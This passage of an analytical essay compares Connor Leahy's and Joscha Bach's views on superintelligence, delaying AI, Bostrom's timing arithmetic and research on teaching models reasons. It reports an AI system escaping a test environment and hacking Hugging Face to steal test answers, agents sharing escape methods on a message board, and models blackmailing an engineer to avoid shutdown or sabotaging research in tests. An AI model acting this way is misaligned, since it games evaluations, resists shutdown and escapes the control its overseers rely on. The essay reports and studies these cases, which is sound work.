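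The law would need a definition, and Leahy admitted that nobody knows where superintelligence begins. He compared AI developers to people driving in thick fog towards a cliff, who should stop or crawl. ControlAI borrowed its definition from a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which covers autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. This suits Leahy because a definition based on threat could include his von Neumanns, which the usual meaning of superintelligence would leave out. But a developer may not know whether a project is criminal until the system exists, so the law would have to rely heavily on its rules for earlier steps.

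Leahy did not expect a disaster alone to persuade people. He said AI had been producing warning shots every two months and nothing had happened, because campaigners have to prepare the bills, public pressure and explanations beforehand. He estimated that over 90% of the people he spoke to in and around Congress had never heard of superintelligence, and that more than 80% left a half-hour meeting alarmed. These figures are a campaigner's impressions of people who agreed to meet him, but they help explain why he thought persuasion could work.

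### What he has kept and what he has changed

Leahy's central prediction has stayed the same. On The Great Simplification in 2025, he said that if a more intelligent species wanted humanity's resources, he expected that species to win. He has also kept the nuclear comparison but has qualified it. According to *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026), he now calls superintelligence "an adversary" instead of a weapon or tool, and says that it would destroy whichever country built it first.

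As evidence, he cited an incident in which an OpenAI system broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to its test. TechCrunch's *Superintelligence is coming. Should we let it?*, a September 2026 podcast episode with Leahy, also took the breach as a starting point. OpenAI found after the breach that several of its agents had been sharing ways to escape through notes on an internal message board. The notes make his 2023 remark about AIs coordinating look less speculative. But because these agents came from one company, the notes are weak evidence about whether AIs with conflicting aims would unite against people.

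Leahy has become less hopeful about how soon people could make advanced AI safe. In 2023 he spoke of ten years to understand neural networks. In 2026 he said that after three generations of work by the best mathematicians, scientists and philosophers, people would "maybe" know how to control superintelligence. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because controlling superintelligence is the harder task. Even so, a ban makes more sense on the longer estimate, since a company cannot plan around three generations of research as it can around ten years.

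Leahy has also addressed the slow succession that his original premise left open. On Modern CTO, the host raised the idea that humanity is a "biological bootloader", a small program that starts a more advanced one. Leahy called this sociopathic because it implied that everyone's children should die for machines. He said he would be happy for his own children to inherit his legacy, and asked under what circumstances people could endorse successors that were not human. He thought this was one of the hardest questions in philosophy and said that nobody had an answer. He objected that the decision was meanwhile falling to "whoever does it first".

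## Where they disagree and what the evidence shows

### Where values come from

Bach told The Inside View that Leahy had misunderstood David Hume's rule that an "ought" does not follow from an "is", meaning that facts alone do not establish duties. Bach agreed that stealing is not good just because people do it. But he thought Leahy had offered a preference instead of an argument, which would let a thief defend himself by saying that he likes chocolate. If people have nothing but preferences to appeal to, Bach said, only conflict and negotiation remain.

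Bach also thought Leahy treated preferences as fixed. He argued that a child can refuse to go to the dentist, but a parent has to want the visit, however they feel about dentists, because the child's health depends on it. He concluded that people should choose values to suit their circumstances, and that any claim about what people ought to do has to start from what is possible and what each choice would lead to.

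Trazzi defended Leahy's wish to keep his mother alive as a test for moral theories, then tried a similar test on Bach by offering to kill his dog in return for $10 and erase the family's memory of it, so that nobody would miss it. Bach said no without giving a reason or working out the consequences, so his judgement came first, as Leahy's does.

Hume's rule is also a problem for the longest game, Bach's standard of keeping agency going for as long as possible. He starts from the facts that every agent has to hold off entropy and that agents that cooperate and adapt tend to last longer than those that don't. To conclude that anyone should cooperate and adapt, he also needs the premise that it is good for agency to last, which doesn't follow from any fact about entropy. The dentist example has the same gap, since tooth decay gives a parent a reason to act only if the parent already wants a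 healthy child. Facts can show that some aims are hopeless and what people would have to give up to pursue others, but they don't determine which of the remaining aims to pursue.

Both men therefore start from something they cannot prove. Leahy's starting point has the advantage of being shared by nearly everyone, while Bach's has the advantage that it could apply to minds without parents, such as AIs. No experiment could decide between them, because even if every intelligent mind came to favour the longest game, by Hume's rule that fact would not show that they ought to favour it.

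The argument over AI successors predates Bach and Leahy's debate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to digital life, and Musk cheerfully agreed. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar charge against people who want to delay AI. They often say that they care impartially about welfare, but impartial concern would include the welfare of AIs, so their case seems to rest on an unstated preference for humans. The post allows for exceptions, for example if AIs lacked morally relevant consciousness. The charge has little force against Leahy, because he never claimed to be impartial, and because people can object to being killed without favouring their own species.

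*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a 2024 journal commentary, argues that a world of brilliant but unconscious machines may have little value. It responds to a proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça to prepare AI successors in case a catastrophe wipes out humanity. The commentary compares life as an unconscious AI to extra years spent sleepwalking, which few people would want even if they could write a great novel or master chess without being aware of it.

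This supports Bach's demand that successors be conscious. It also helps Leahy, because the AI in the usual extinction story is a tool pursuing a badly specified goal, and nobody designed it to have qualities worth passing on. All three works discuss successors in general, not the 2023 debate, which Trazzi's interview addresses directly.

### Dying and dying out

Trazzi read Bach Leahy's warning that if nobody did the work of alignment, "you die, Joscha". "I expect to die within the next 30 years or so," Bach replied. He said he was certain to die without AGI but might not with it. He also conceded Leahy's main point, that good AGI would not happen by itself and somebody had to build it.

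Bach answered a warning about everyone's death by talking about his own. He could accept dying because he saw himself as part of a family line. His parents, he said, were content to die once they had done their part for their generation, and he felt the same. Extinction would kill the children too and end the line, so Bach's reasons for accepting his own death are reasons to fear extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly argued that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everybody, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

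When asked about the chance of doom within a century, Bach said that even in the best case, people would gradually evolve into something present humans would no longer care about. But Leahy was warning about something that would cut people's lives short, which gradual evolution need not do.

Bach's reply does identify a real harm from waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.7%. Assuming that AGI would end these deaths, a one-year delay would be expected to save more people now alive than it loses if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

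This rule is slightly too strict, because those who die during the delay would have gained nothing from an AGI that killed them anyway. If the risk is *p* now and *q* after a year of safety work, waiting saves more lives when

0.993(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

The year's work has to lower a risk of 20% to about 19.4%, but it only has to lower Leahy's 90% to 89.9%. A delay therefore has to reduce the risk by less when someone thinks the danger is greater.

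Counting deaths treats a newborn and a 90-year-old alike. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counted years of life instead. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejected the usual comparison with Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching at once then gives a longer expected life than never launching if the risk of extinction, *x*, satisfies

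(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. Even Leahy's 90% would pass, since a tenth of 1,400 years is 140. Nearly everything depends on the 1,400, however. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would put the limit at 33%.

The 97% also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allowed for waiting, the best delay was usually a few years at most, though longer if the risk started very high and safety work went slowly. He favoured moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the actual system to study. This plan assumes that they could keep the system contained while they studied it, which Leahy doubted.

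Bostrom also noted that better medicine would make waiting less dangerous. If people could foresee age-related decline slowing by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. This helps Leahy's case, because his proposed ban would exempt AI systems built for biology.

These calculations do not include future generations. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall. Anyone who counts people who might live later will accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called it "abhorrent" to argue for accelerating AI in present circumstances, as he thought Bostrom had done. Haggstrom is 58, so under Bostrom's model he has more reason to hurry than most people.

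The arithmetic would probably not change Bach's view much either way, because he cared more about the survival of agency than about the number of people saved. For everyone else, the main unknown is how much safer a year of work would make AI, and experiments can provide some evidence on that.

### Whether capable minds come to cooperate

Bach thought AI companies were training their models the wrong way. He told Trazzi that people lie either to gain an advantage or because they fear punishment, and he believed that training a model on a set of rules taught it the second kind of lying. He had known communist society in East Germany and did not admire people who behave well only to avoid punishment, and he wanted AI that understood reasons.

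Trazzi answered that children also learn under pressure, and asked whether Bach would punish his own. Bach said his family was nonviolent, but that this rested on the parents' "monopoly on violence", which they had used only once.

Anthropic has since moved in Bach's direction. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude models should think and act, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it keeps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model reasons changes its behaviour. Earlier models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several sets of examples, then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

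| Examples used in training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists a temptation like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of examples showed the AI always behaving well in situations very like the test, but they made little difference. Adding the AI's reasons helped much more. The examples of advice were the least like the test, since the AI faced no temptation, but they worked with far less text and gave the best results on a broader audit. The most important step in preparing them was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In other experiments, documents about the constitution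 and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for reward.

These results support Bach's view that reasons teach more than examples of obedience. They offer less support for his hope that minds will discover the right reasons themselves, because people wrote the constitution and trained Claude towards it. "Reasoning" here means the explanation a model gives the user, which may not be what drives its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Leahy had worried about this kind of gap when he said an AI might understand what people want without caring about it.

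They also warned that a good test score can be misleading. Training directly on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits, so a developer could lose a warning sign without making the model much safer. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

Models have also misbehaved outside fiction. Huamani (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. The news raised concerns that models might later do more harm, and both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails.

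These breaches are evidence against an assumption in Bostrom's plan, that researchers could contain a new AGI while they studied it. They are weaker evidence about the models' values, since a system can leave a test environment without intending to harm people.

None of this tests Bach's claim about conscious AI, since the researchers did not establish whether any of these models is conscious. The findings also provide little evidence about superintelligence. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized models, called the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem, and could not rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action in an untested situation. To test Bach's claim better, researchers could give several capable models different starting values, let them reflect without rewarding them for agreeing with people, and then see whether they still cooperate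 when betrayal would benefit them.

### Whether anyone can slow AI down

"Whenever does anything get better when you delay it?" Bach asked Trazzi. He thought cars had become safe because people built them, saw what went wrong and dealt with it. If governments had slowed the research, he said, cars would have arrived later and been worse. He made the same argument about the internet, where laws against child pornography and other abuses followed the abuses. He thought an agency that had to approve each new platform in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, might have left people with teletext. Bach proposed tying every new law to a measurable benefit and letting the law lapse if it failed to deliver that benefit.

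This is a good argument about technologies whose accidents people survive and can learn from. Leahy feared an AI accident that would leave nobody alive to pass laws in response. Bach admitted that AI might be the first technology to break the pattern, though he would find that "somewhat surprising". He also made an exception for biology, where he thought openly publishing work on pathogens was a bad idea.

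Bach argued that the great powers had to build nuclear weapons once it was possible, and that non-proliferation mainly meant countries with the bomb stopping others from getting it. He cited Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for promises about its borders that proved worthless. (He called the agreement the Belgrade Accord, but it was the Budapest Memorandum of 1994.) He expected the same race for AGI, because no major power could accept another having it first. Leahy drew the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons, arguing that states could outlaw superintelligence and check on one another, as they do with bomb-making.

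The history of nuclear weapons partly supports both men. Nobody prevented the first bombs, but eighty years later only nine countries have them, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had built. Inspectors have relied on a bottleneck that Bach himself mentioned, the large plants needed to produce plutonium or enriched uranium. Today's leading AI models need huge data centres, which are also hard to hide. But Bach pointed out that the brain learns from far less data on much slower hardware, so better methods might one day need far fewer chips, and a treaty that limited data centres could then fail. According to the summary in MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy [HQ VERSION]* (2023), Leahy thought AI progress had natural limits but that humanity would probably be in danger before reaching them.

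Two of Bach's claims are hard to reconcile. He called AGI "almost inevitable", yet he feared that people might cause another AI winter and lose their last chance to build it. If people can cause an AI winter, they can slow AI down. He could reply that rules would stop useful AI in some countries while dangerous work continued elsewhere, but that is a claim about bad regulation, not about whether delay is possible.

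AI companies have said they would accept some delay. By September 2026, according to Huamani, Anthropic had announced steps to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict. But after the breaches, Anthropic and OpenAI had paused only some of their testing, which does not by itself delay the next model.

Competition makes it hard for any one company to wait. Huamani reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety. Bach had described a similar race, but Coxon treated it as a reason to raise the alarm.

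A law could bind every company in a country at once. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which is close to what Leahy wants. The same week, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place before it was too late.

A ban would do badly on Bach's test for new laws because its main benefit would be preventing a disaster, which nobody could measure after two or five years. Its sponsors could promise only narrower results, such as the number of large training projects that inspectors had stopped.

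Sanders's plan is evidence of political interest in slowing AI, but not of a law's chances of success. A law could succeed only if the United States and China accepted limits that each could verify. If progress slowed for several years without moving to other countries or to developers with fewer chips, Bach would have been wrong about what people can control.
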